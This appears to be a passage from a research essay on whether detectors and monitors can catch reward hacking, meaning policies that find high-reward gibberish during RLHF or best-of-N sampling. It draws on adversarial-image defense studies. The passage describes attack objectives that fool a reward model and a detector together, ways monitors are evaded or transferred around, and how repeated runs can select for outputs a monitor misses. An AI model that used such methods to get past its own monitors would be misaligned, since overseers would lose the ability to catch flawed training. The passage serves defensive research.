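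The nearest published attack, by Bukharin and colleagues, searches in the opposite direction, for text on which two reward models disagree. An attack on a disagreement detector could instead use the reward

$$r_1-\lambda\,|r_1-r_2|$$

This favors text that both models score highly. A developer could change TOMPA in a similar way by subtracting any detector's output from the score. The most useful result to report would be the share of strings that outscore a good answer and pass the detector at a threshold chosen in advance.

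### Whether ordinary training would find joint failures

Developers may not need a detector that survives every attack, because ordinary training may be too weak to find text that fools both the reward model and the detector. The image studies give this view some support. People who understood each detector designed the successful attacks by hand, often after other attempts had failed, whereas a training run doesn't redesign its own objective when it gets stuck. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace this manual work. AutoAttack, a leading one, only partly succeeded against two defenses that they had broken completely.

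Theory is also somewhat reassuring about best-of-N sampling. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on the effect of evaluator errors that rises by only about 41% when the number of candidates increases from 512 to 262,144. This reassurance doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which learns from earlier scores.

Reinforcement learning needs only a detector's scores, so unlike many image attacks, it can also exploit detectors with useless gradients. One of the thirteen image defenses deliberately made its gradients useless, and its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues worked out how to change the image at each step by averaging across 20,000 randomly altered copies, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

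TOMPA needed about 800,000 scored responses to find gibberish that a reward model scores highly, with no detector to evade. A detector would make the search harder, but no one has measured by how much. It therefore seems reasonable to rely on a detector when optimization is weak, as in best-of-N sampling or a short training run with a KL penalty, but riskier in a long run.

### Keeping the detector out of the reward

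Developers can also leave the detector out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop training. Training then doesn't reward the policy for evading it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes using the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop and to choose training settings.

Image attacks that don't target the detector create similar conditions. Kalita and Singh ran one on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared several detectors. The table shows the AUROC of three of those detectors as the allowed change to each color value grew.

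| Largest change | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps of 255 | 37% | 72% | 83% |
| 4 steps | 11% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps | 2% | 88% | 73% |

The energy score got worse as the attack got stronger, because the attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong label. The score's formula implies the same weakness for high-reward gibberish, and keeping the score out of the objective doesn't fix it. Mahalanobis distance improved as the attack got stronger, which makes it a better candidate for a separate monitor.

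*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested 16 detectors and concluded that none was adequate against attacks. Only two, both based on Mahalanobis distance, detected some of the attacks on a large image classifier. *TriScore* had the best average AUROC against ten attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but its lowest AUROC was 62%, and its results on some classifiers were not much higher.

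Repeated training runs can still indirectly select for text that a separate monitor misses. Suppose a developer discards every run that triggers a warning and tries again with new settings. If the monitor misses 5% of bad runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad runs passes. Choosing the highest-reward run among those that pass would then favor that bad run.

The monitor also needs to differ from any detector inside the reward. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of one defense on separate halves of the data and attacked only the first. The resulting images fooled the second copy 98% of the time. A policy that learns to evade one distance penalty might therefore also evade a similar monitor outside its reward.

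How often a monitor checks the policy also matters. One of the maths runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* went from coherent solutions to empty responses in about 20 steps. A monitor that checked only every 100 steps could have missed the whole transition, although the developer could still have returned to an earlier version of the policy.

### Refreshing the detector with new labels

A developer can also retrain the detector whenever the policy produces garbage that the detector misses. In some experiments, retraining reward models on successful attacks stopped those attacks, but other attacks still worked.

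Detectors for images show the same pattern. Two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested were trained on attacked images. On handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of new attacks made with the same method. When the attack was designed to fool the detectors as well, it succeeded every time and changed the images only about 10% more than before.

Training on examples from a weak search can even do harm. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defense that randomly removed pixels and reconstructed the image before classifying it. When its designers also trained the classifier on attacked images, it reached 32% accuracy under a stronger attack. The same kind of classifier trained on attacked images without the reconstruction step reached more than 40%. The defense probably did worse because the attack used in its training was too weak to find its worst failures. Useful retraining therefore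 needs examples from a strong search against the current detector.

Checking for garbage also requires a judgment from outside the system, because reward models can share errors that don't show up in their scores. Human labels should be cheap for plain garbage, since a reader can recognize it at a glance. If 1% of a policy's responses are garbage, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.1%, the sample needs about 3,000 responses for the same chance.

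A developer who reads the highest-reward responses first should find optimized garbage sooner than one who samples at random. The developer would need to include responses that the detector accepted, because any that both the reward model and the detector misjudged would be among them. Fluent wrong answers would take longer to label and might require an expert. No published study seems to have repeated this cycle with a reward-model detector, so it's unclear how long each refreshed detector would keep working.
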